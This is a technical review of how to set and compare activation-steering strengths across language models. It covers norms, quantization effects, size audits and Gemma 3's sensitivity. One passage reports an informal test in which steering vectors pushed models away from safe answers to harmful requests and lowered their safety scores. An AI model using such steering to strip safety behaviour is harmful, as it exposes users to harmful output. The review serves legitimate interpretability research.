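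In float16, Gemma 3's activations became infinite at every size from 1 to 27 billion parameters, according to *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025), a post by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth. This affects older graphics cards that support float16 but not bfloat16. Unsloth's workaround keeps the activations in bfloat16 and uses float16 only for matrix multiplications.

A later change to Unsloth's code (rolandtannous, 2025) performs the embedding multiplication and RMSNorm in float32. In tests accompanying the change, Gemma 3 1B had a perplexity of 57.3 on hardware that supports bfloat16 and 81.5 on hardware that doesn't. A model can therefore produce valid numbers in both formats but behave differently, so a coefficient tuned in one may not suit the other.

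Rounding in bfloat16 can also erase weak edits. Adding less than about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of an entry's value leaves that entry unchanged. A vector of length 4, for example, is about 0.007 percent as long as a typical activation at layer 23 of Gemma 3 12B. If the activation's length is spread fairly evenly over its entries, rounding would remove the vector from nearly all of them.

### Quantized models

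Many researchers load models with their weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. *Rule vs. Consequence* loaded all its models in the 4-bit format NF4 and states that this inflates activation norms. It reports a norm of about 430 at layer 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, compared with about 50 in float16 models. On these figures, the study's coefficient of 60 would correspond to about 7 in a float16 model, since each is about 14% of the norm.

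The evidence for inflation is weak. The author did not repeat the experiment at full precision or report norms for the same Qwen model measured the same way in both formats. The study's Llama result is also evidence against a general effect. To match the relative strength in a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, the author used a coefficient of 2, which implies a norm of about 14. If 4-bit loading had multiplied that norm by 8.6, as claimed for Qwen, the original norm would have been below 2, but Lim and colleagues measured 8 at a nearby layer of the same Llama model.

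The gap could instead come from which tokens the mean includes. In a 50-token prompt where the other tokens have a norm of 50, a first token with a norm of 19,000 would raise the mean to about 430. The study does not report which tokens it averaged over, so this is only one possibility.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited steering and related methods in 17 models. They steered Qwen3 32B in both 8-bit and bfloat16 form and obtained effects of 4.9 and 4.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. This suggests that 8-bit loading does little harm to steering. The experiment does not test whether quantization inflates norms, because they scaled each edit to the activation norm. If 8-bit loading had doubled every norm, the edits would have doubled too, and the effect would have stayed the same. They did not test 4-bit loading.

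Measuring the reference norm in the quantized model itself gives the right scale whether or not the inflation is real.

### The argument for relative strength

The case for using c to compare models rests on four premises:

1. Later branches receive the stream through a normalization, so they respond to its direction and not to its length.
2. How far an addition turns the stream depends on the length of the addition relative to the stream.
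3. The reference norm is close to the norm of the activations that the edit changes.
4. Edits of equal relative strength have comparable effects on the behaviour of different models.

The first premise follows from the architecture of models such as Llama and Gemma, but it fails for OLMo 2 if that model's branches read the stream unnormalized. The second follows from geometry if the angle between the added vector and the stream is also similar. The third depends on careful measurement.

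The fourth premise needs experimental evidence. The other three imply that a model and a rescaled copy of it need the same relative strength, but not that two models with different weights do, because later layers may amplify a 10 percent change in one model and cancel it in the other. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* assumes the fourth premise when it states that its relative strength "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". Its results do not depend on this assumption, since the researchers selected the best strength for each concept separately.

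Some evidence on damage supports the premise. *How Far Can You Steer?* steered four models with seven to eight billion parameters toward or away from seven behaviours, in 56 settings chosen to limit losses on three standard tests. The increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.819 with relative strength. Larger fractions therefore do more harm fairly consistently, but the correlation could be high even if one model tolerated twice as large a fraction as another. The paper still recommends choosing settings separately for each model.

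Effects on the intended behaviour are less uniform. Srivastav compared two ways of computing a language direction in Qwen3.5 2B, with edits of matched relative size. One direction turned English answers into Chinese in 24.5 percent of cases and the other in 11.2 percent. From Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5 and 25.2 percent. Within one model, edits of equal relative size can therefore differ in effect by about a factor of two, depending only on the vector's direction.

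*Look Before You Steer* may contain a counterexample involving depth. Steering at layer 24 of its smaller model made the text incoherent, which the paper attributes to a force 2.5 times as large as at layer 22. The paper also says that the force of a given coefficient scales with the activation norm. If so, the relative strength was the same at both layers, and the absolute size of the edit does not explain the incoherence well. Layer 24 may have tolerated a smaller fraction of its activation norm than layer 22.

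### An audit across model sizes

In an audit published in August 2026, Wu and colleagues first built difference-of-means vectors for concepts such as Paris, using a few sentences about each concept and a set of neutral sentences. They added each vector at one fixed layer with one fixed coefficient and measured how much this raised the probability that the next token would be a related word. The effect rose steadily with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which made larger models appear easier to steer. A 2025 study of Llama 2 models had found the opposite.

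The fixed coefficient did not produce the same intervention in each model. The vectors had their natural lengths, and the edit amounted to anywhere from 12 to 27 percent of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore changed three parts of the method:

- They scaled every edit to the activation norm.
- They replaced the next-token probability with a contrast: the change in log-probability for words related to the concept, minus the change for words related to a similar one, such as Tokyo for Paris.
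- They chose the operating point, meaning the layer and the strength, on some of the concepts and tested it on the others.

A concept passed if its vector raised the contrast, the vector for the paired concept lowered it, and random vectors had no such effect.

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed operating point | Pass rate, selected operating point | Mean effect, selected operating point |
|---|---|---|---|
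| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The two columns of pass rates are not directly comparable because the first uses eight concepts and the second uses 24. With eight concepts, each one changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

With all three corrections, steering worked at every size and the upward trend was no longer statistically significant. The estimated slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Over the about 4.5 doublings from the smallest model to the largest, this slope adds up to a difference of 1.4, while the effects of neighbouring models in the table differ by as much as 10.

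The interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling the concepts and treats the five models as fixed, although each is a separate training run. An ordinary regression through the five mean effects in the table gives nearly the same slope, with an interval of roughly −4 to +4. Wu and colleagues report no detectable trend but do not claim to have shown that there is none. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

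### Which correction removed the trend

The raw units alone do not appear to have created the false trend. Wu and colleagues combined raw or normalized strengths with a fixed or selected operating point, using the contrast as the measure and the same 24 concepts throughout. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62) with raw strengths and a fixed operating point, and +0.31 with normalized strengths and a selected operating point.

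Raw units alone therefore did not cause the trend, which was no longer significant once the researchers used the better measure, even with raw strengths. They conclude that the trend depended on the combination of raw units, the next-token measure and the fixed operating point, and that correcting any one of them removes it. The four combinations support this only for the measure. Showing that normalizing strengths is also sufficient would require testing normalized strengths with the original next-token probability, which this analysis doesn't do.

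The interval for the fully corrected version, from −2.87 to +4.05, is also eight times as wide here as in the main analysis. The paper attributes this to using three test prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the number of prompts would normally widen an interval by at most about 40 percent. The wider interval is close to the one from the simple regression, which is another reason to distrust the narrow one from the main analysis.

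The audit is a mild test of raw units. The relative size of the raw edit varied by a factor of only 2.3 between the Qwen3 models, because the natural length of each vector already compensated for most of the difference in scale. The audit shows that normalization was not decisive within one family when the vectors kept their natural lengths. It is not evidence that raw coefficients will work across families, where norms can differ by factors of thousands.

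The operating point had a large effect on pass rates. At the fixed one, two thirds of the way through the network with c = 1, the pass rates could be misread as showing a decline in the larger models. When depths of 40, 60 and 80 percent were compared, every model did best at 80 percent. Since that was the deepest option, the best depth could be even later.

The best relative strength varied more between models than the best layer did, and Wu and colleagues warn that normalizing by the activation norm "does not guarantee equal functional dose". The useful range can also be narrow. In their example, the Paris vector at c = 0.2 led Llama 3.1 8B to move an ordinary two-sentence story to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower, but at c = 0.35 the model only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France".

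The audit's main search covered strengths from c = 0.25 to 4. It selected the strength with the largest contrast in log-probability and did not check whether the model could still write coherent text, so some of the selected strengths may be too high for practical use.

### A shared breaking point in four families

In June 2026, a researcher published an informal test of relative strength in instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It used the multi-layer convention, adding k · m/√d in layers between 40 and 90 percent of the model's depth. The vectors pushed the models toward or away from safe answers to harmful requests, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the results.

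Without steering, the safety scores were 98.9 percent for Gemma, 89.6 for Qwen, 88.6 for Llama and 62.7 for Mistral. Steering toward safety improved all four. Gemma and Qwen reached their best scores, 100 and 97.3 percent, at k = 1. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the scores. Adding the vector at every token had a stronger effect than adding it only at the last one, but the last-token version stayed stable over a wider range of strengths. At k = 3, all four models broke down. The researcher concluded that they failed at the same relative strength because the formula had removed the differences in norm between them.

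This is some support for the fourth premise, since a raw coefficient would be very unlikely to break models with very different norms at the same value. The size of the failing edits is also plausible. In a 32-layer model with a width of 4,096, k = 3 adds 4.7 percent of the norm at each of about 16 layers. Under the earlier assumptions, these additions add up to between 42 and 75 percent, somewhat above the 35 percent that ruined Llama's story in the audit.

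The agreement is only rough. If the models still worked at k = 1 and had all failed by k = 3, their limits could differ by almost a factor of three. The write-up reports no confidence intervals. It also reports no results for random vectors of the same length, so the breakdown may reflect a general tolerance for disturbance that has little to do with safety.

Models with the same upper limit on strength also don't necessarily have the same best strength. Gemma could improve by only 1.1 points before reaching the maximum score, while Mistral could improve by 37, so the test can hardly show whether k = 1 had the same effect on both.

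## When equal relative strengths have unequal effects

Lim and colleagues calibrated the strength of one steering direction in five models. Four of the models needed an added vector about half to two thirds the length of a typical activation, but Gemma 3 12B needed one only a twentieth the length of its typical activation. Dividing by the activation norm removed most of the difference between the models, but left a factor of up to 13 for Gemma 3 that the norm cannot explain.

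### One direction in five models

The direction pushes a model toward replying that it cannot answer. Lim and colleagues computed three difference-of-means vectors, which compared answerable questions with questions that give too little information, maths problems that have no solution, and questions with a false premise. They scaled each vector to length 1 and extracted the direction the three most had in common, which was almost identical to their average. They then added this direction at every token position of one layer.

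| Model | Layer | Median norm | Relative strength c | Raw coefficient α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8.01 | 0.65 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 18 | 35.12 | 0.65 | 22.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 74.79 | 0.50 | 37.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 269.90 | 0.65 | 175.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23 | 60,778.64 | 0.05 | 3,038.93 |

Llama's coefficient of 5.21 is less than 0.01 percent of the residual-stream norm in Gemma 3, so it would almost certainly have no effect there. Using Gemma 3's coefficient in Llama would make the original activation negligible, because the coefficient is about 380 times Llama's norm.

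Swapping the relative strengths is a much smaller mistake, but still a serious one. Using Llama's relative strength of 0.65 on Gemma 3 would produce a vector of length 39,506, 13 times the calibrated length, and using Gemma 3's 0.05 on Llama would produce one of length 0.4.

Among the first four models, the raw coefficients differ by a factor of 34, but the relative strengths differ by a factor of only 1.3. A researcher who had calibrated Llama would have found the right coefficient for Gemma 2 9B by measuring only its norm, but the same method fails badly in Gemma 3.

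### How the calibration chose a strength

Lim and colleagues first searched for the best layer and then for the best strength at that layer. They used a language model to judge whether each reply conveyed that the question had no reliable answer, and simple rules to flag invalid outputs, such as replies that had fewer than five characters or repeated the same few words. They considered only strengths with at most 10 percent invalid outputs and chose the smallest one whose success rate was at least 95 percent of the highest rate among them.

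Suppose that the success rates at strengths of 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 are 70, 84, 85 and 87 percent, and that 12 percent of the outputs at 0.8 are invalid. The strength of 0.8 is excluded for its invalid outputs. The best remaining rate is 85 percent, and 95 percent of that is about 81 percent, so the rule picks 0.5.

The rule favours the weak end of the working range and compares each model only with its own best result. The effects were still similar across models. In the final tests, the steered models declined 88 to 99 percent of the answerable questions they had attempted without steering.

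The four models agree partly because the grid was coarse. The researchers tested strengths from 0.2 to 1.1 in steps of 0.15, so if success rises steadily with strength, a model for which they chose 0.65 needed a strength between 0.5 and 0.65. For Gemma 3 they used a separate grid from 0.01 to 0.1, and their choice of 0.05 likewise means it needed between 0.04 and 0.05. The three models at 0.65 could therefore have needed anywhere from 10 to 16 times the strength that Gemma 3 did.

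The separate grid probably did not cause the gap. While searching for a layer, the researchers tried strengths up to 0.3 in Gemma 3, and only a narrow range of low strengths kept invalid outputs within the limit. In Llama, strengths of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 were too weak to reach the 95 percent threshold.

### Why a large norm is not enough

Lim and colleagues attribute Gemma 3's small c to its large activation norm. A large norm explains why α is large, but c is α divided by that norm, so the size of the norm has already cancelled out.

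By the rescaling argument, dividing Gemma 3's embeddings and the learned gains on its branch outputs by about 7,600 would reduce its activation norm to about 8, like Llama's. Its answers would stay the same, apart from the effect of the small constant in the normalization. The required coefficient would fall to 0.4, but c would remain 0.05, so Gemma 3's large norm does not explain its unusual relative strength.

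The other models also show no sign that a large norm reduces c. Gemma 2 9B has 34 times Llama's norm but needs the same relative strength.

Some other factor could still have caused both the large norm of Gemma 3's activations and their sensitivity to small additions.

### Content-bearing norm

An activation can be long without containing much information about the text. Write it as h = s + r, where s is the average activation over many prompts and r is the part specific to the current one. The content-bearing norm is the typical length of r. If a researcher adds αv̂ and the gains are 1, the next branch receives

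√d · (s + r + αv̂) / ‖s + r + αv̂‖

The normalization divides all three parts by the same number, so the added vector is α/‖r‖ times as long as the prompt-specific part, however long s is.

Two activations can both have length 100 even if the first has a shared part of length 60 and a specific part of length 80, while the second has a shared part of length 99.5 and a specific part of length 10. A vector of length 10 has a relative strength of 0.1 in both cases, but it is one eighth as long as the first activation's specific part and as long as the second's.

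If f is the content-bearing norm divided by the full norm, a strength of c relative to the full norm is a strength of c/f relative to the content. The difference in f would fully account for the calibration if f were 13 times smaller in Gemma 3 than in Llama.

The norms come from the last token of each prompt, so the first token is not the reason. But outlier dimensions can increase the norm of every activation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that massive activations can dominate the norm while adding little variance, because they stay roughly constant across inputs.

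Jeong's measurements show that a difference of this size is possible. The average similarity between unrelated sentences was 0.997 in the base Gemma 3 1B and 0.491 in Mistral 7B. If a shared vector causes the similarity, f is the square root of 1 minus the similarity, which gives 0.055 for Gemma and 0.71 for Mistral, also a factor of 13 apart. The exact match is a coincidence, since the Gemma model was much smaller, had no instruction tuning and ran in a number format that produced invalid values in its later layers.

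Gemma 2 looks more ordinary. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average activation for each token type in GPT-2 and a Gemma 2 model. The typical distance of these averages from their common centre was 0.6 to 0.7 times the centre's length in Gemma 2's deeper layers, and about 0.8 times in GPT-2's early and middle layers. This puts f at roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in both models, though it may be somewhat higher because averaging over contexts removes part of the content. This range fits the ordinary relative strength that Gemma 2 9B needed. If content-bearing norm explains the calibration, the same measurement in Gemma 3 12B should give an f of about 0.04.

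No published measurement appears to split Gemma 3 12B's norm in this way. The nearest evidence is in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, which scored how similar activations are from layer to layer. Removing each layer's direction of greatest variation across the passages raised Gemma 3 12B's score from −17 to +31 percent. The same step raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 15 points and lowered Qwen3.5 9B's by 2.

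One direction therefore dominates the variation in Gemma 3 to an unusual degree. This is only suggestive evidence about s, because the method subtracts the average activation before it looks for such directions and so cannot measure s. Dividing each token's activation by its norm had almost the same effect on the score, so a few tokens with very large activations may be responsible.

### Sensitive layers, effective directions and short tokens

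Gemma 3's later layers may also amplify an edit more than Llama's do. A vector added at layer 23 of Gemma 3 12B passes through 24 more layers. If the relative size of the resulting change grew 11 percent faster per layer than in another model with 24 layers left, it would end up 13 times larger than in that model.

A third possibility is that the direction itself is unusually effective in Gemma 3. Lim and colleagues mention that it overlaps with the direction for refusing unsafe requests more in Gemma 3 than in the other models, so it might push toward declining in two ways.

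Their control with random vectors is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. They tested each model on unanswerable questions it had declined without steering, adding a single random vector with the same norm as that model's steering vector.

| Model | Relative strength of random vector | Questions still declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.65 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.50 | 80% |
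| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.05 | 58% |

The random vector had at least as much effect in Gemma 3 as in the other models, although it was 10 to 13 times smaller relative to the norm. Gemma 3 therefore seems generally sensitive to additions. The evidence is thin, because a different random vector might have given a different result. The researchers also chose questions that the unsteered model had declined, so any disturbance could only lower the refusal rate. Testing a random vector at strength 0.05 in Llama would show how much of the drop comes from this selection.

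Noise in the steering vectors is an unlikely cause of the unequal effects. A noisy vector needs more strength because only part of its length points in the useful direction. But when Lim and colleagues re-extracted the shared direction from balanced subsets of their data, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.994 in all five models.

The anomaly may also have a more mundane cause, since the researchers measured the norm at the last prompt token but added the vector at every token. If the other tokens in Gemma 3 had norms of about 4,700, the calibrated vector would have a relative strength of 0.65 at those tokens, and the anomaly would disappear.

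Norms at the last token are fairly uniform. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the standard deviation of these norms was 5 to 13 percent of the mean at each layer of Gemma 2 2B after the first three. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found more variation in a Gemma 2 model than in Llama and Qwen models. Neither result rules out a large difference in norm between the last prompt token and other tokens.

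*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports such a difference in Qwen3 1.7B. The mean norm was 1,577 over the prompt tokens but only about 840 over the generated tokens, so an edit of length 1,000 is 63 percent of the prompt norm and 119 percent of the generated-token norm. The edited activations had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the originals, which is what adding a perpendicular vector 1.2 times as long as the activation would produce. The generated-token norm was therefore evidently the better reference. However, the two norms differ only by a factor of about two, and a mismatch would have to be a factor of thirteen to explain the Gemma 3 result.

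### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could test these explanations by running the same experiment on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Measure the norm separately at the last prompt token, the other prompt tokens and the generated tokens.
2. Subtract the average activation and measure the length of what remains.
3. Add many random vectors, setting their length first as a fraction of the full norm and then as a fraction of the content-bearing norm, and record how much the next-token probabilities change.
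4. Repeat the third step with the steering direction.

If the first step shows no large difference between positions, the random vectors distinguish the remaining explanations. The predictions below assume that only one explanation is true.

| Explanation | Equal fraction of the full norm | Equal fraction of the content-bearing norm |
|---|---|---|
| Little content-bearing norm | Larger effect in Gemma 3 | Equal effects |
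| Sensitive later layers | Larger effect in Gemma 3 | Larger effect in Gemma 3 |
| Unusually effective direction | Equal effects | Equal effects |

The gains of the next normalization complicate the second step because they can shrink some dimensions and enlarge others. Multiplying both r and the added vector by those gains before comparing their lengths would be better.

Another check takes less compute and needs only the differences of means from the original calibration, before the researchers scaled them to length 1. If the mean activations for answerable and unanswerable questions are 13 times closer together in Gemma 3, relative to the norm, then a strength of 0.05 moves an activation by a typical share of the distance between those means.

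### Working strengths in other studies

Published relative strengths vary widely even within one model. The blog post *Same recipe, different curves* steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward formal language. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) made four models' reasoning longer or shorter and reported the range of coefficients that produced almost no failed outputs. Dividing those coefficients by the paper's norms gives relative strengths. The study of moral reasoning with 4-bit models provides another pair of values.

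| Behaviour | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Formal language, best strength | 0.04–0.055 | 0.197 |
| Moral reasoning, strength used | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Longer reasoning, highest safe strength | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Declining to answer, calibrated strength | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The values for Qwen differ by a factor of about 12, nearly as much as the gap between Gemma 3 and the other models in the calibration. The strengths of 0.65 and 0.05 can therefore be compared with each other, because the same researchers used the same method for both, but not with strengths from other studies.

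Part of the spread comes from the norms. Bhandari and Wade report a mean norm of 267.1 at layer 14 of Qwen2.5 7B, whereas Lim and colleagues found a median of 74.79 at layer 18 of the same model. Norms usually grow with depth, so layer 14 should have had the smaller norm. The Llama figures, 9.4 at layer 16 and 8.01 at layer 13, agree well. The Qwen discrepancy could arise because the mean includes first tokens with very large norms, if those norms are larger relative to other tokens' norms in Qwen than in Llama at these layers.

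With the smaller norm, Qwen's highest safe strength would be about 0.53 instead of 0.15, fairly close to Llama's 0.85. The blog post may have the same problem. It finds that Llama needs about 3.6 times Qwen's relative strength, and the two norms for Qwen also differ by a factor of 3.6. The post does not report its norms, so readers cannot tell whether Qwen is really more sensitive than Llama or whether the reference norm was too large.

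Dividing by the norm still narrows the spread across models in Bhandari and Wade's data. The highest safe coefficient for longer reasoning ranged from 4 in Mistral 7B to 200 in Gemma 2 9B, a factor of 50. As relative strengths, the four limits ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, a factor of less than 6, or less than 3 if the smaller Qwen norm is used.

The best relative strength also depends on the behaviour and the vector. In the blog post, the best strength for sentiment in Qwen was 0.087, roughly twice that for formality. Vectors of the same size can cause different kinds of damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared a combination of three sparse-autoencoder directions with random directions that changed the length and angle of the activations by the same amount. The combination filled 7 of 72 texts with placeholder words. The random directions did so in only 6 of 2,400, but they reduced the variety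 of words by about a third.

A model may respond to a direction at some layers but not others. Lim and colleagues found high success rates only in a band of middle layers. The three original vectors worked best at slightly different layers, so any single layer was a compromise among them.

A steering vector of the same strength has a larger effect when it is added at more token positions. Bhandari and Wade normally added the vector only at the latest token. Their multiple-choice test, MMLU, needs only one pass through the model, so each question received a single addition, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried. When they added the vector at all positions, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. A strength may therefore seem safe on such a test only because the vector was added so few times.

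The number of layers steered can affect the published figure even more. *calibrating activation vectors using norm*, the informal test in which four model families broke down at the same setting, spread small additions over about half of each network. At a width of 4,096, its best setting for Gemma and Qwen would add a fortieth as much at each layer as the 0.65 that Lim and colleagues used at a single layer, although the additions accumulate.

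Quantization seems to matter less. For sentiment steering, Bhandari and Wade found that 8-bit and 4-bit models needed coefficients 0.74 to 1.12 times those of the 16-bit versions. Adjusting for the norm changed this range only slightly, to 0.76 to 1.15, so the norms must have been nearly the same in all formats. This is further evidence against the claim that 4-bit loading inflates Qwen2.5 7B's norm severalfold.

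The best multiplier in *Deep Noir* was about 1.0 for Gemma and 0.2 for Llama and OLMo. These multipliers scale a vector of length 450, not the residual-stream norm, so Gemma's higher value does not by itself contradict Gemma 3's low tolerance. The method keeps only the vector's dimensions that belong to selected attention heads. With one head, that leaves 64 of 2,048 dimensions in Llama 3.2 1B and 256 of 1,152 in Gemma 3 1B. If the direction is spread evenly over its dimensions, the vectors added at the best multipliers have lengths of about 16 in Llama and 212 in Gemma.

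The fivefold difference in the multiplier thus becomes a thirteenfold difference in length. The paper estimates a length of 720 for a typical one-head edit with a multiplier of 0.2, but removing entries from a vector of length 1 cannot make it longer, so the edit's length can be at most 90. Converting these lengths into relative strengths would require each model's residual-stream norm at the steered layer, and the paper gives only a general range of 200 to 800.

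### The shape of the dose-response curve

Models can also differ in how the effect changes as the strength increases. In *Same recipe, different curves*, formality in Qwen2.5 7B rose to a peak and then fell, while in Llama 3.1 8B it kept rising until the text became incoherent. A wrong reference norm cannot cause this difference, because it stretches the curve horizontally without adding or removing a peak. A search that stops when the effect stops rising would find a usable strength for Qwen, but for Llama it would continue until the text became incoherent.

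The two models may differ less than it seems. Qwen's formality fell as its text degenerated, so in both models the best usable strength lies below the point where coherence fails. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predicts a peak, and in their experiments stronger steering eventually lowered MMLU accuracy. Llama's steady rise could be the early part of a curve that peaks beyond the point where coherence fails.

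*FineSteer* (2026) reports a similar contrast with a different steering method. Llama 3 improved steadily as the strength rose from 1.5 to 4.0. Qwen2.5 scored near zero at 1.5, did well between 2 and 3, and deteriorated sharply above 3. These are raw strengths, however, so the same interval may cover all of Qwen's range but only the rising part of Llama's.

Lim and colleagues found almost the reverse. Success in Llama peaked at 0.65 and then declined as more outputs became invalid, while Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B reached a plateau. Scoring may explain some of this difference, because Lim and colleagues count an incoherent reply as a failure, whereas the blog post scores formality from the words in the text and checks coherence separately. The shape of the curve is therefore not a fixed property of a model family.

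The effect of steering can depend more on the behaviour being steered than on the model family. In all four of Bhandari and Wade's models, steering in the positive direction lengthened reasoning gradually, and in Qwen the median rose from 203 to 258 tokens before outputs began to fail. Steering in the negative direction shortened reasoning by only 12 to 30 percent before the models abruptly started to return empty answers. A researcher who has calibrated the positive direction therefore cannot assume that reversing the sign will have an equal and opposite effect.

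The models also differ in how much accuracy they lose past the limit. At a relative strength of 0.284, Qwen's accuracy in the blog post fell from 0.57 to zero on MMLU and from 0.54 to zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama still scored 0.36 and 0.37. If the norm used for Qwen was 3.6 times too large, the vector added to Qwen was about as long as its whole activation, and the comparison is weak evidence about which model is more robust.

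A flat curve can result from a bad vector rather than a model that is hard to steer. Mistral 7B barely responded to the formality vector. When the blogger extracted that vector again from different subsets of the data, the cosine similarities between versions were −0.81, −0.29 and +0.69, so the method had not found a consistent direction. The sentiment vector for the same model was stable, with a similarity of 0.95, and it worked.

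In Gemma 3, the usable range may shrink as models get larger. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test in which a vector pushed Gemma 3 models toward calling the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while still solving simple coding problems, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The vector came from one pair of words in one sentence, and the coding test had only five questions. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant mechanisms, which would make a specific false answer especially hard to induce. Lim and colleagues, however, got Gemma 3 12B to decline questions without such difficulty once they had found a small enough strength.

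## Measuring strength by angle or by effect on the output

Gemma 3 12B needs about a thirteenth of the relative strength that suits Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can also measure an edit by how far it turns the activation, by how large it is compared with the normal variation along the steering direction, or by how much it changes the model's output. Two edits that are equal by one of these measures usually differ by the others.

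### From relative strength to angle

Adding a steering vector of relative strength c at right angles to the activation turns the activation by arctan(c) and multiplies its length by √(1 + c²). A branch output of the same relative length, also at right angles, has the same effect.

| Relative strength c | Turn | Increase in length | Cosine with the steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 0.1% | 0.05 |
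| 0.2 | 11.3° | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 33.0° | 19.3% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 45.0° | 41.4% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63.4° | 123.6% | 0.89 |

For perpendicular additions, the angle contains the same information as c, so restating the Gemma 3 and Llama calibrations in degrees does not reconcile them. At 2.9 and 33.0 degrees, they are still a factor of 11 apart. The angle does show that increasing c changes the activation's direction less when c is already large. Going from c = 1 to c = 2 doubles the length of the addition but turns the activation by only another 18 degrees.

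Real activations are rarely at exact right angles to the steering direction. Let a be the cosine between the activation and the direction before the edit, and γ the cosine a researcher wants afterwards. The activation has a component of a · ‖h‖ along the direction and one of √(1 − a²) · ‖h‖ at right angles to it. Adding αv̂ changes only the first. To reach the target, the ratio of the two components must be γ/√(1 − γ²):

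(a · ‖h‖ + α) / (√(1 − a²) · ‖h‖) = γ / √(1 − γ²)

Solving for α gives

α = ‖h‖ · (γ · √(1 − a²) / √(1 − γ²) − a)

Additions of the same size relative to each token's norm can leave tokens quite differently aligned with the concept. To reach a cosine of 0.5 with the concept direction, a token that starts at 0.2 needs an addition 0.37 times its norm, and one that starts at −0.2 needs 0.77 times its norm. If both receive 0.58 times their norm, the right amount for a token that starts at zero, they end at cosines of 0.62 and 0.36.

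Some steering methods rotate activations or interpolate between an original and a transformed version. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* notes that these methods have no setting directly comparable to a relative strength. Their angles can mislead too. One method rotates the activation inside a fixed two-dimensional plane, and if a share p of the activation's length lies in that plane, a rotation by φ turns the whole activation by an angle θ with

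cos θ = 1 − p² · (1 − cos φ)

If the activation's projection onto the rotation plane is 0.3 times as long as the activation itself (p = 0.3), a 90-degree rotation in that plane turns the activation by only 24 degrees. For any method, comparing the activation before and after the edit gives the total angle and the length ratio.

### Direction and length in seven models

In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva published a study that separates the change in direction caused by an addition from the change in length. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They steered at one layer, three quarters of the way through each network.

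They first tested whether an activation's length (its norm) carries information about these concepts. For each model and dataset, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the full activation, on the activation scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. Scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. With the length alone, accuracy ranged from 45 to 58 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. For example, on one sentiment dataset with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 92.5 percent with the full activation, 92.4 percent with the scaled activation, and 53.4 percent with the length alone.

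The result fits the architecture, since the branches of these models have no access to the norm. The test is weak for the Llama and Qwen models because their norms varied so little that scaling them to 1 hardly changed the data. Gemma 2 9B is more informative because its norms varied a lot, but its probes were the least accurate, at 58 percent on truthfulness.

The table shows how much norms varied at the steered layer, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

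| Instruction-tuned model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

At the last token, Gemma's norms varied far more from prompt to prompt than Llama's and Qwen's. Over all prompt tokens, Llama's and Qwen's varied more, because the first token's very large norm dominates their figures. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's variation to its post-branch normalization. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* found little variation in Gemma 2 2B, which has the same normalization.

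Variation of this size makes adding a fixed vector an imprecise way to set the angle. For example, a vector could be half as long as the average activation and perpendicular to the activation it is added to. In Gemma 2 9B, this vector turns a last-token activation by 47 degrees if the activation's norm is one standard deviation below average, and by 18 degrees if it is one standard deviation above. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angles are 29 and 25 degrees. In Gemma, the angle varies less when the vector is added only to generated tokens, because their norms vary less.

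### Whether to preserve the norm

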